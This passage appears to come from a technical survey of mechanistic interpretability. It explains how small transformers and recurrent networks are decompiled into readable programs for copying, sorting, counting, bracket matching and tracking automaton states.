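Later layers work in the same way, with a separate variable for each path by which information can arrive. This requires an assumption about layer normalization, which rescales a vector x before it enters a layer. Normally, the scale depends on the vector itself. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace it with negligible effect on the network's outputs:

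$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad (x-\bar x)\,\gamma'+\beta$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, γ and β are learned, and γ′ is the replacement scale. Without this assumption, the division mixes all the variables, and the score no longer splits into separate terms. If the two sides are exactly equal, the program's outputs are provably identical to the network's.

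The resulting program can have millions of lines. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Each variable is kept and each head adds a moved copy, which makes five, and treating the MLP layer's inputs separately doubles that. A four-layer network thus goes from 2 variables to 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. In the last layer, each head needs a select line for every pair of its 2,000 inputs, which accounts for about 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

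### Pruning and simplifying the program

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues remove connections and test whether the output changes. They train a gate for every connection, balancing keeping the output probabilities close to the original network's against using few connections. A learned constant replaces whatever a closed gate removes. In the same step, they learn the constant scale for each layer normalization.

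They avoid writing out all 16 million lines by pruning in stages. They first prune whole connections between heads and MLP layers, then split what remains into paths and prune those, and finally prune individual terms of the attention scores. They also try to divide each MLP layer into functions of one variable, which are easier to interpret.

The last step replaces learned matrices and functions with simple ones, called primitives, from a library. One primitive matrix selects equal tokens, another selects the previous position, and a third gives all positions equal weight. A primitive function might keep only the largest entry of a vector. Huang and colleagues accept a replacement only if the program still agrees well enough with the network. If no primitive fits a matrix, they make its entries sparse and round them to whole numbers where possible. For an MLP function, they examine which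 inputs produce which outputs.

Primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the output projections and 19% of the MLP operations in the published programs. The method therefore automates much of the reduction, but a person still has to interpret many of the remaining matrices and functions.

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the network on at least 90% of inputs, a threshold they chose by common sense. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position where the network was trained to answer. The program is compared with the network's outputs rather than the correct answers, so a good program also has to reproduce the network's mistakes.

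### The extracted most-frequent-character program

For the task of finding the most frequent character, the method reduced a four-layer network's program from 16,201,616 lines to 3. A one-layer network's program went from 56 lines to the same 3:

1. Average all the tokens so far, with equal weights.
2. Use each character's share as its score, and disregard special tokens.
3. Apply a softmax to the scores.

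The network reads "hello" between a start token and a separator, so there are seven tokens. At the separator, the average is 2/7 for l and 1/7 for each of h, e and o, so the output is l. The program doesn't need the sorting steps of Weiss and colleagues' version because it only has to output the most frequent character, which has the largest score. The program matched the one-layer network on 99% of inputs and the four-layer network on virtually all of them.

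Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks from different random seeds. Pruning left seven different circuits, but they all decompiled to the same program, because a program does not specify which head or layer carries out each step. Another advantage over a circuit diagram is that one aggregate line applies to a string of any length, while a circuit is usually tied to particular positions in inputs of a fixed length.

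### Which networks can be decompiled

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) proposed a conjecture about length generalization, which means correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. If a short RASP program exists for a task, a transformer trained on short inputs should also handle longer ones. Huang and colleagues wanted to test this conjecture. If these transformers succeed because they run such a program, it should be possible to extract the program.

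They trained small transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, using inputs of up to 50 tokens for training and up to 150 for testing. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules, such as all strings of a's whose length is divisible by four. For the languages, the network had to identify every symbol allowed next. In the table, a task or language counts as generalizing if at least one network handled the longer inputs.

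| | Decompiled |
|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks, generalizing | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks, not generalizing | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, generalizing | 9 of 14 |
| Formal languages, not generalizing | 0 of 3 |

The extracted programs also include readable ones for copying, sorting and matching brackets. But some of the successes are easy cases. Three of the nine language programs use no attention, and one of these always makes the same prediction.

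The three failures on algorithmic tasks are also weaker evidence than they seem. The tasks were copying strings with repeated symbols, binary addition, and parity (whether the number of 1s is even). Even at the lengths used in training, the addition network got only 50% of answers right and the parity network 94%. A network that has not learned its task is unlikely to contain a short program for it, regardless of how it performs on longer inputs.

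Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds for each of the eight successful tasks and found that the link between generalizing and being decompilable is close but not exact. On one task, which interleaves three majority votes, they decompiled two networks although none of the ten generalized. On a copying task, all ten generalized but they could decompile only seven.

A pruned program can also pass the 90% test but fail it after simplification. Substituting primitives lowered the match from 92% to 80% in one published program and from 94% to 86% in another. Both were alternative versions, and another network trained on the same task gave a program that stayed above 90%.

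### Whether failure reflects the network or the method

Huang and colleagues argue that researchers should not expect to decompile networks that fail on longer inputs. Such a network may rely on a collection of heuristics that no short program can express, and they regard a failed decompilation as a finding about the network. They acknowledge that the method could also miss a short program if a constant can't replace the scale in layer normalization or if an MLP layer can't be divided. They consider this uncommon because a constant could usually replace the scale in networks that generalized.

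They tested another possible explanation, that networks that fail on long inputs might behave too erratically there for any short program to reproduce. They took six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but poor on the longest inputs, and required the program to match the network only up to length 50. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, replacing the scale with a constant still reduced the match to nearly zero. Erratic behaviour on long inputs therefore explains about half of these failures. The other three networks answered almost perfectly at the shorter lengths by some method that D-RASP did not capture.

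The decompilation failures are harder to attribute to the network for the five languages on which it generalized. One of these languages contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s that include at least one 0 and have no 1 after the last 0. Theory predicts that C-RASP, a related dialect that works by counting, can't express this language. Huang and colleagues suspect that their network looked better than it was because the random test strings were too easy.

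That does not explain the failure with brackets nested up to three deep. The method succeeded for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, and the depth-3 network was also perfectly accurate on longer strings. A short program for depth 3 almost certainly exists, because the depth-4 program only counts brackets and compares the counts with a limit. The network may have learned something else, but the method failed when it replaced the scale in layer normalization with a constant, the same step at which it failed for the other four languages.

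These networks may use the division in layer normalization as part of their algorithm. When Huang and colleagues kept the original layer normalization, most of the networks that had failed still needed many connections, which suggests that the assumption about layer normalization is not the only obstacle. But a network can spread a simple calculation over many connections, so needing many of them does not mean that the program must be long. Their answer is plausible for networks that fail on longer inputs, but failure to decompile a network that generalizes is not good evidence that no short program exists for it.

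## Copying, sorting, counting and matching brackets

An attention head can look up a value in a list by putting nearly all of its attention on one position, or average the values at many positions by spreading its attention over them. Copying and sorting depend mainly on lookup, and counting mainly on averaging. The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small transformers, using the decompilation method described above, show how networks use both operations.

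### Copying a list without repeats

One of these transformers, with two layers of one head each, copies lists in which no number occurs twice. It reads a start token, the list and a separator, then writes the list again one number at a time and finishes with an end token. Its program has two main steps:

1. Every position attends to the position before it and stores the token it finds there.
2. The current position attends to the position whose stored token equals the current token, and outputs the token at that position.

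For the list 14, 23, 6, 9, the first step stores the following.

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | separator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored token | start | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

If the network has just written 23, the second step finds the position with a stored 23 and outputs the token there, which is 6. A special rule makes the separator retrieve the first number. After the 9 there is no number left to retrieve, and a constant bias toward the end token stops the copying.

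The head in the second step is an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It needs the first layer because attention can only compare information already present at two positions. Until the first layer stores the 23 at the 6's position, that position contains no information that the 6 came after a 23.

The program gave the same output as the network on 94% of inputs. Seven of ten networks trained from different random seeds handled longer lists. Huang and colleagues also decompiled seven networks and got three different programs.

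Transformers form this pair of heads on other versions of the task too. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) replaces the numbers with random vectors, so the network has to match by correlation instead of exact equality. Standard transformers reliably developed the same two heads, at about the time the loss on unseen data dropped sharply. Models without attention did much worse with similar training.

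To copy a list backwards, a network can store at each position the token before it, then find the earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token stored there. But the current token also matches itself, and the token stored at its own position is the wrong neighbour. One extracted program removes this wrong neighbour by storing the separator, instead of the previous token, at every position after the separator.

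### Repeated tokens and longer contexts

In the list 14, 23, 6, 23, 9, the 6 and the 9 each follow a 23. After writing 23, the network has two equally good matches, so it splits its attention between the right answer and a wrong one. Matching the last two tokens solves this, because the pair 14, 23 appears only before the 6 and the pair 6, 23 only before the 9.

Huang and colleagues trained a second network on lists in which numbers can repeat but adjacent pairs can't. Its first layer stores the two previous tokens separately. The second layer then adds two attention scores, one for a match with the current token and one for a match with the token before it, and only the correct position gets both.

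That program came from a copy of the network saved during training. In the finished network, the MLP layer instead combined each token and its two predecessors into one value, with a separate dimension for every combination of three tokens. The algorithm kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. On lists of 101 to 150 tokens, the saved copy was 99.8% accurate and the finished network was 99.7% accurate.

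Deeper networks can match more than one token by chaining heads that attend one token back. In an eight-layer transformer studied in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024), such a chain let each position represent the two tokens before it from the third layer on. A head in the fifth layer then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two tokens. The training sequences came from hidden automata, but this head appeared to match the tokens themselves rather than the hidden states that produced them.

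*Repeat After Me* (2024) estimated the length of the match from a trained network's errors. The researchers repeated a short run of tokens in each string, usually with a different token after the repeat. Accuracy was steady for repeats of up to four tokens and began to fall at five, much as it would for a program that looks up the last five tokens. This evidence is indirect, since another method could fail at the same length, but it is easy to collect and doesn't require examining the weights.

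Copying by matching runs of symbols, whatever their length, fails when the string contains a longer repeat. With only two symbols, repeats soon appear. There are 32 different runs of five bits, so any string of more than 36 bits must contain one of them twice. Huang and colleagues' best network for copying random bits got none of the strings of 101 to 150 bits right.

Repetition confuses matching by content. A network could avoid this problem by copying by position, which means counting the items copied so far and reading the next one. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) tested transformers that copy segments of a user's message and found that they attended mainly by content. Networks trained on less repetitive text copied longer segments better but did worse on more repetitive text. This trade-off would be expected if the training data affects how much a network relies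 on content, since positions are harder to count in longer segments.

### Sorting by finding the next larger number

A network that writes a sorted list one number at a time doesn't have to compare every pair or work out each number's rank. It only has to find the smallest number larger than the one it has just written. Huang and colleagues extracted this rule from a transformer with one layer and one head. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, it works as follows:

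1. The separator attends most to the smallest number, so the network writes 4.
2. After that, the current number attends to larger numbers, and most of all to the one just above it. From 9, it attends most to 10 and less to 15.
3. The MLP layer sharpens the result, keeping only the number with the largest share of attention.
4. From 15, no number is larger, so attention spreads over the whole list. The MLP layer turns this blurred average into the end token.

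Because of the sharpening step, the attention can be imprecise. The right number has to score highest, but others can get some attention too. All ten random seeds produced networks that sorted longer lists, with the same pruned circuit and very similar attention matrices (an average correlation of 0.96). The published program has a 90% match after simplification, which is only just enough to count as a success.

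*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) studies a two-head network with no MLP layer, so attention has to do the sharpening. The network sorts ten different numbers between 0 and 50. Early in training, both heads attended to the next larger number and copied it, and the ranges of numbers they handled overlapped. Later, they divided the numbers between them, so that each head copied only certain ranges.

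Urdshals and Urdshals explain this division by how steeply the attention scores fall. Suppose the network has just written 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15. If the scores fall at a constant rate of 1 per unit, 12 scores 3 higher than 15, and the softmax gives 15 about a twentieth of the attention that 12 gets. If the gap were only 1, the larger number would get more than a third as much attention as the smaller one, so separating close numbers requires a steeper fall. A head that covers shorter ranges can have a steeper fall with weights of the same overall size.

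They tested this by changing the gaps in the training lists. As the average gap grew, the ranges became longer and the scores fell less steeply. The steepness was nearly inversely proportional to the average gap, which varied about tenfold. Because they controlled the gaps, this is good evidence that the training data determines how finely the heads divide the numbers.

Among datasets with similar average gaps, the heads' roles also depended on how much the gaps varied. With little variation, one head did nearly all the sorting. With more variation, one head copied every number while the other attended to the same numbers but lowered their logits, which is called copy suppression. With still more variation, the heads split the numbers between them.

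Replacing the copy-suppressing head's output with its average left accuracy unchanged, but it slightly raised the loss and made the network's predictions less confident. Urdshals and Urdshals conclude that the head makes a small correction that favours the right answer. Researchers have proposed that similar heads in the language model GPT-2 instead reduce overconfidence.

As the heads divided the numbers between them, the local learning coefficient fell. This is a measure of complexity that is lower when the weights can vary more without raising the loss. The same thing happened without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only reason the network moved to a simpler solution. Some pairs of neighbouring numbers were so far apart that they made up less than half a percent of the training cases each head handled in a given range. With the simpler solution, the loss on these pairs was between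 0.3 and 0.62, compared with less than 0.04 on common cases.

### Counting with averages

Attention weights sum to 1, so a head that attends equally to every token computes proportions rather than totals. For example, it computes the same average for aab and aabaab, because two-thirds of the letters in each string are a's. Proportions are enough to find the most frequent letter, as in the extracted program described earlier, but not to count how often it occurs.

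A start token solves this, as it did in RASP, because it always occurs exactly once. With one in front of aab, a's make up 2/4 of the tokens and the start token 1/4, so there are two a's. In the longer string the shares are 4/7 and 1/7, so there are four.

In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) examined how the design of a one-layer network affects its counting strategy. The task is to replace each symbol in a sequence with the number of times it occurs, so A, B, D, D, B, B becomes 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3. Most of their experiments use sequences of ten symbols from an alphabet of 32.

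Transformers can count how often a symbol occurs using two strategies. In relation-based counting, attention compares the current symbol with all the others, and the MLP layer only reads off one number. In inventory-based counting, attention mixes the symbols without providing a usable count, so the MLP layer does the counting, with a separate neuron for each symbol in the alphabet.

Relation-based counting is easiest to see without a softmax. Give each symbol a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and let the start token's vector be the sum of all 32. Each position attends with weight 1 to the start token and to every copy of its own symbol, and with weight 0 to everything else. For a B in the example, the residual stream then contains the B it started with, three more B's and the start token's vector. Its product with the start token's vector is

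$$1 + 3 + 32 = 36$$

For a symbol that occurs n times, the result is n + 33, so one hidden neuron is enough to recover the count.

For inventory-based counting, suppose attention averages the six symbols and adds the result to the current one. At a B, if three of the six symbols are B, the amount of B is 1 + 3/6. Each hidden neuron measures the amount of one symbol, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. The neuron for B outputs 3/6, while the others output 0 because their values before the ReLU are negative. The sequence length is fixed, so the proportion of Bs determines their count without a start token.

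With an embedding of at least 32 dimensions, Behrens and colleagues could construct exact solutions with the following numbers of hidden neurons.

| Attention | Strategy | Hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the symbols, softmax, start token | Relation-based | 1 |
| Depends on the symbols, no softmax | Relation-based | 1 |
| Depends on the symbols, softmax, no start token | Inventory-based | 32 |
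| Same for every input | Inventory-based | 32 |

The trained networks largely matched the table. With a softmax but no start token, accuracy approached 100% only when both the embedding and the hidden layer had at least about 32 dimensions. Adding a start token removed the need for a wide hidden layer. Without a softmax, the network doesn't need a start token, which the RASP version of this task had not suggested.

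Behrens and colleagues also examined a trained network with a softmax, a start token and only two hidden neurons, which was 99.9% accurate. Its attention to the start token varied with the count. When they fed the MLP layer artificial mixtures, the predicted count changed with the start token's share and hardly depended on which other symbols were present. This is stronger evidence than the attention pattern alone that the network uses the start token's share to count. But the network differed from the solution they had constructed. It attended less to copies of the current symbol than to other symbols, so each extra copy left more attention for the start token, whereas in the RASP program each extra copy leaves less.

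A narrow embedding causes errors because 32 vectors can't all be at right angles in fewer than 32 dimensions. Some vectors overlap, so other symbols contribute slightly to each symbol's count, and the trained networks without a softmax tended to count too high. Small overlaps don't change the answer, because it has to be a whole number. A softmax can also suppress the overlaps by concentrating attention on exact matches, and the embedding's width then only needs to grow with the logarithm of the alphabet's size.

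When a network is wide enough for both strategies, it is unclear which one it uses. Some trained networks showed signs of both.

In another task that researchers call counting, the network reads, for example, 12 and 16 and has to write 12, 13, 14, 15, 16. Huang and colleagues found that it mostly uses a lookup table that raises the logit of each number's successor. It needs attention only to find the first number and to stop at the last. Only one of ten random seeds gave a network that handled longer sequences.

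### Matching brackets by comparing totals

A string with one type of bracket is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and if, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The string `)(` meets the first condition but not the second.

The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets, which is how many are still open. Researchers often limit the depth. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that earlier theoretical work showed that attention networks of fixed size can handle brackets of limited depth but not unlimited depth.

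Huang and colleagues' network for a maximum depth of four has one layer and lists the symbols allowed next at every point. Its extracted program first averages all the tokens so far with equal weights, which gives the shares of the start token (s), opening brackets (o) and closing brackets (c). The MLP layer then applies three tests:

- An opening bracket is allowed if o − c < 4s.
- A closing bracket is allowed if o > c.
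- The string may end if o = c.

Because the start token occurs once, 4s is the share that four brackets would have.

| String so far | Start | Opening | Closing | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | opening, end |
| (() | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | opening, closing |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | closing |
| (()) | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | opening, end |

The second test enforces the second condition one bracket at a time, and the program keeps no record of earlier errors. Given `())(`, it would reject the third bracket, but after the fourth the totals are equal again, so it would allow the string to end. The network never encountered this case because its inputs were always valid.

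Long strings may be harder for this program because, after 150 brackets, one bracket changes the shares by less than one percent, and the MLP layer has to detect that difference. The network's accuracy was 100% on strings of up to 100 tokens and 98.3% on longer ones.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes another method, which uses hand-set weights to handle brackets nested up to two deep without comparing totals or calculating depth. The model marks every opening bracket that is directly followed by a closing one, ignores those pairs, and repeats. In `(())(()())`, the first round removes the three inner pairs and leaves `()()`, which the second round removes.

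### Why a single head can mislead

With several types of bracket, counting brackets is no longer enough. After `[(`, the only closing bracket allowed is `)`, so the network has to identify the most recent bracket still open. Wen and colleagues found that accurate networks usually do this without the attention pattern of the textbook stack method.

Their main theorem explains why so many patterns work. It concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. A matched pair that has already closed should not affect the next prediction, so its two contributions to the second layer's attention output must cancel:

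$$e^{\,\text{score of opening}}\; W_V x_{\text{opening}} \;+\; e^{\,\text{score of closing}}\; W_V x_{\text{closing}} = 0$$

Here x is a bracket's vector from the first layer, $W_V$ determines what the head copies from it, and both products have their mean subtracted, as layer normalization requires. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition.

Suppose a string has one open bracket, and more and more closed pairs are inserted after it. If each pair leaves a small remainder, the remainders add up. Layer normalization then scales the total back to a fixed size, which shrinks the open bracket's contribution towards nothing. Eventually the network can't determine whether that bracket was round or square. A network that predicts optimally at every length must therefore satisfy the condition that closed pairs leave no remainder. Wen and colleagues also showed that this condition is sufficient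 if a deep enough network replaces the MLP layer.

The condition constrains attention and copied values jointly, so each can vary a lot. A closing bracket can get three times as much attention as its partner if its copied value is a third as large and points the opposite way. Equal attention to every token can also work if matching brackets have exactly opposite copied values. The attention pattern is then the same for every string of a given length, so it contains no information about the brackets. Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed this way and got more than 99% accuracy. As in counting, such a network needs a start token, because otherwise it would give the same answer after `(` and after `((`.

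A second theorem shows that we can turn a large random transformer into a close approximation of any given smaller one by setting some of its weights to zero. We can also do this for two smaller transformers that behave differently and make the two resulting networks share one chosen weight matrix, so inspecting a single matrix isn't always enough to tell how a network behaves. The theorem is only weak evidence about ordinary training, which doesn't produce networks in this way.

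Wen and colleagues used ordinary training on two-layer networks with one attention head per layer. The networks learned strings with two types of bracket, nested up to four deep, and each design was trained from 40 random seeds. To compare the networks' attention patterns on a fixed string of 16 brackets, they summed the squared differences. The average distance was 2.20 for networks with position information and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. The distance fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only bracket type and depth, so much of the variety depends on what the first layer passes on.

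Networks that violated the balance condition more were less accurate on strings about 16 times as long as those used in training. Penalizing networks for changing their predictions when a balanced string came first reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The theorem is therefore informative about trained networks, despite its strict assumptions.

The programs extracted in 2026 support this warning. The depth-four network attends equally to everything, one of the patterns Wen and colleagues had shown to be possible. Its attention pattern alone reveals nothing about how it handles brackets, but the algorithm becomes readable once the MLP layer's three tests are included.

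The network for depth two gives opening and closing brackets unequal attention, so its averages are not the true shares. Later parts of the program compensate using the current token and a constant bias toward opening brackets. Huang and colleagues relate this imbalance to results by Wen and colleagues and note that it may cause errors on very long strings, but the network was perfectly accurate up to the tested limit of 150 tokens. The network for depth twelve has a second MLP operation that corrects errors made by the first. Examining a single component of either network would suggest a flawed algorithm, although the whole program works.

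Extracting the whole program avoids the problem of inspecting parts in isolation, but it has so far worked only on an easier task. Huang and colleagues' bracket networks all handled a single type of bracket, for which comparing totals is enough, and the method failed at depth three. Small transformers can learn much harder versions of the task. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), two-layer networks with one head per layer learned 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They correctly closed between 98.2% and 100% of widely separated pairs, which they could not have done by comparing totals alone.

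## Tracking state in transformers and recurrent networks

To match brackets of one type, a network has to know how many are still open. That number is a state, which summarizes everything in the string so far that can affect what comes next. A finite automaton has a finite set of states and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current one and the next input symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

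Here $\sigma_t$ is the symbol at step t, and $q_t$ is the state after reading it.

The parity automaton has two states, even and odd, which record whether the number of 1s read so far is even or odd. Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. If the automaton starts in the even state and reads 1101, its states after each digit are odd, even, even and odd.

Another automaton tracks the order of cups that someone shuffles on a table. With three cups, its states are the six possible orders. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two cups gives BAC, swapping the last two gives BCA, and swapping the first two again gives CBA. This is the card-shuffling task described earlier, but the network must combine many shuffles instead of two.

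A recurrent network can follow an automaton directly because it updates its state vector once per symbol. A transformer with six layers has only six sequential steps, however long the input is, although each layer works on all positions at once.

### Fixed points of a recurrent network

Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, showed how to find out where a trained recurrent network stores its states. Their networks run in continuous time, so the weights determine a velocity F(x) for the state vector x. Leaving constant offsets aside,

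$$F_i(x) = -x_i + \sum_k J_{ik}\tanh(x_k) + \sum_k B_{ik}u_k$$

where u is the input and J and B are weights. At a fixed point, F(x) = 0 and the state stays where it is. To find these points, Sussillo and Barak minimize

$$q(x) = \tfrac12\,|F(x)|^2$$

starting from many states that the network visits while performing its task. This also finds unstable fixed points, which are hard to find by running the network because it moves away from them.

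Close to a fixed point x*, a small displacement v changes at a rate of approximately F′(x*)v, where F′ is the matrix of partial derivatives. The displacement shrinks along eigenvectors of this matrix with negative eigenvalues and grows along those with positive eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is complex, its real part determines growth or decay and its imaginary part gives the speed of rotation.

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the method with a system of two variables:

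$$F(x) = \big((1-x_1^2)\,x_2,\;\; \tfrac12x_1 - x_2\big)$$

It has fixed points at (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). The matrices of derivatives at (1, ½) and at (0, 0) are

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\ \tfrac12&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\ \tfrac12&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues of the matrix at (1, ½) are −1, so this point is stable. The point (−1, −½) is also stable. At (0, 0) the eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37, so this point is a saddle, which attracts the state in one direction and repels it in another. From almost any start near the middle, the system settles at one of the two stable points, so it can store one bit. The boundary between the starting states that lead to each stable point runs through the saddle.

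### Storing three bits

Sussillo and Barak then trained a 1,000-unit network to store three bits. Each of its three inputs occasionally delivers a pulse of +1 or −1. The matching output must hold the sign of the last pulse and ignore pulses on the other two inputs. Treated as an automaton, the task has 2³ = 8 states. They searched from 600 starting points and found 26 fixed points.

| Fixed points | Unstable directions | Apparent role |
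|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | Store the eight combinations of bits |
| 16 | 1 | Separate neighbouring combinations |
| 2 | 4 | None |

A pulse pushes the state away from one stable point and towards another. To see what the saddles do, Sussillo and Barak studied the change from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) while gradually increasing the pulse size from 0 to 1. Larger pulses brought the network closer to a saddle, until it crossed over to the new memory. Because they varied the input, this is better evidence for the saddle's role than the map of fixed points alone, although they report the test for only one of the 24 possible bit flips. The network also has more saddles than it seems to need, since some pairs of memories have more than one between them.

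Some tasks have no finite set of states. Sussillo and Barak trained a network with 100 units to output the average of the last two input pulses, which could be any size, so it had to remember two continuous quantities. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, where q is small but not zero. At each of these points, two eigenvalues were close to zero and the other 98 directions decayed quickly. The state drifted along the sheet, but too slowly to matter during a trial of about 30 seconds.

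Sussillo and Barak tested this account by replacing the network with linear approximations, always using the one for the nearest slow point. The approximations were much more accurate for storing a new pulse (mean squared error 0.0067) than for moving the previous pulse to its new place in memory (0.074). They caution that all their tasks were simple and that the method may not help with tasks that need many dimensions.

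### From a recurrent network to a Python program

If a network's hidden states form separate clusters, each cluster can serve as a state of an automaton, and the automaton can be written as code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this with a method called MIPS, which has four steps:

1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that performs the task perfectly.
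2. Simplify the weights with changes of coordinates that leave the outputs the same, and round weights that are almost whole numbers.
3. Group the hidden states into clusters and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers. The network then becomes a set of lookup tables.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables, and put them in a Python loop.

For example, one network adds two binary numbers, reading one bit of each at a time. Its hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS labelled with two bits. The extracted program combines the two bits just read with the carry. It outputs 1 when an odd number of the three are 1, and sets the next carry to 1 when at least two of them are. This is the standard method of adding with carries. Michaud and colleagues used a program-verification tool to prove that the code correctly adds binary numbers of any length, which testing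 alone could not show.

The change of coordinates can make the program much easier to read. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has read, MIPS without this step produced formulas full of constants such as 483 and 190. With the step, it produced a program that moves five stored numbers along by one place and adds them up.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including parity and running sums modulo 3. In January 2024, Michaud and colleagues also gave the tasks to the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write a program from examples of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Michaud and colleagues meant the comparison only to show that the two approaches complement each other.

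The 30 failures are more informative about the method because a recurrent network had learned every task in the benchmark perfectly. MIPS failed, for instance, on running sums modulo 4 to 8 and on balanced brackets. One common cause was noise, which put a few wrong entries in the lookup tables, so no simple formula fitted them. Another was that some networks, such as those that take a majority vote, use continuous quantities instead of a finite set of states.

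Recurrent networks can also use waves. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained one with 256 units on addition modulo 113 and found six key frequencies throughout the network. Three of its four weight matrices needed 12 components each for perfect accuracy, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. The matrix that carries the state from one step to the next needed 32. The final state contained the cosine and sine of the angle $w_k(a+b)$ with a relative error of at most 1.7%.

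Removing any one frequency from the output weights left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing two at once left it at 100%, but removing three lowered it to 87.3%, four to 28.3% and all six to chance. Rangamani calls this account a complete description of how the network adds, but it does not explain how tanh produces the products in the addition formulas. The original account of the transformer also lacked this step. The network adds only two numbers, so it also has little need to keep a state for long.

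### Composing actions in a tree

A transformer with too few layers to update a state one action at a time can still work out what a group of actions does to any state. For example, swapping the first two cups and then the last two always moves the front cup to the back, whatever order the cups are in. If the same two swaps follow, the network can work out the effect of each pair in parallel and then combine the results. The first pair moves A to the back and the second moves B, so ABC becomes CAB.

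Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton in this way. Let $h_{t,l}$ be the combined effect, after layer l, of the last $2^l$ actions up to position t. Each layer joins two neighbouring groups, with the earlier one on the left:

$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\;h_{t,\,l-1}$$

Each layer doubles the number of actions combined, so seven layers are enough for 100 actions. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input. The depth of this one grows with the logarithm of the length.

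Transformers need only a constant number of layers to simulate some automata. Parity needs one layer, because an attention head can count the 1s and the MLP can determine whether the count is odd.

Three cups also allow constant depth. Number the places 0, 1 and 2. Swapping the cups at places i and j moves a cup from place p to place i + j − p modulo 3, and this formula also holds for the cup that stays where it is. If the sums i + j for successive swaps are $s_1, \ldots, s_T$, a cup that started at p ends up at

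$$s_T - s_{T-1} + s_{T-2} - \cdots \pm p \pmod 3$$

For the three swaps that turned ABC into CBA, the sums are 1, 3 and 1. Cup A started at 0, so it ends at 1 − 3 + 1 − 0 = −1, which is place 2 modulo 3. The calculation requires only the parity of the swaps, which determines the signs, and a sum modulo 3. A network can compute both in a fixed number of layers.

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer of constant depth can simulate any solvable automaton, which breaks down into counters that wrap around and memories that an input can overwrite. The transformer may have to be extremely wide, since the width in their construction grows at least exponentially with the number of states. An automaton that tracks shuffles of five cups is not solvable. No transformer of constant depth and reasonable width can track these shuffles unless TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth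 can solve by counting, is the same as another class, NC¹. Most computer scientists doubt that the two are the same.

These results show that the weights exist. To test whether training produces them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. The best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on every finite automaton, including shuffles of five items. More complex automata needed more layers. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell with further training. For an automaton that moves left and right along a line with walls at both ends, some attention heads located the most recent contact with a wall, as in a two-layer solution the researchers had constructed. The researchers did not establish which shortcuts the other networks had learned.

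### Where shortcuts break

A shortcut can depend on quantities that a step-by-step solution never uses. The one-layer solution for parity first counts the 1s, so the MLP layer has to learn which counts are odd. In 100 random bits, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time, so a network has little chance to learn about counts outside that range.

Liu and colleagues found this weakness in trained transformers. Accuracy fell when they changed the proportion of 1s, with errors concentrated on counts that were rare in training, and it fell sharply on longer strings. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, kept perfect accuracy in all these tests. It also learned to track five-item shuffles when the training data revealed few of the intermediate states, while transformers often failed.

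*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) divides state tracking into four levels of difficulty, which correspond to ways of changing a variable in a computer program.

| Kind of change | Example in code | Example from this section |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | `let x = 4` | |
| Overwrite with a value | `x = 2` | Storing three bits |
| Update from its own value | `x = x + 5` | Parity, three cups |
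| Copy or swap variables | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | Five cups |

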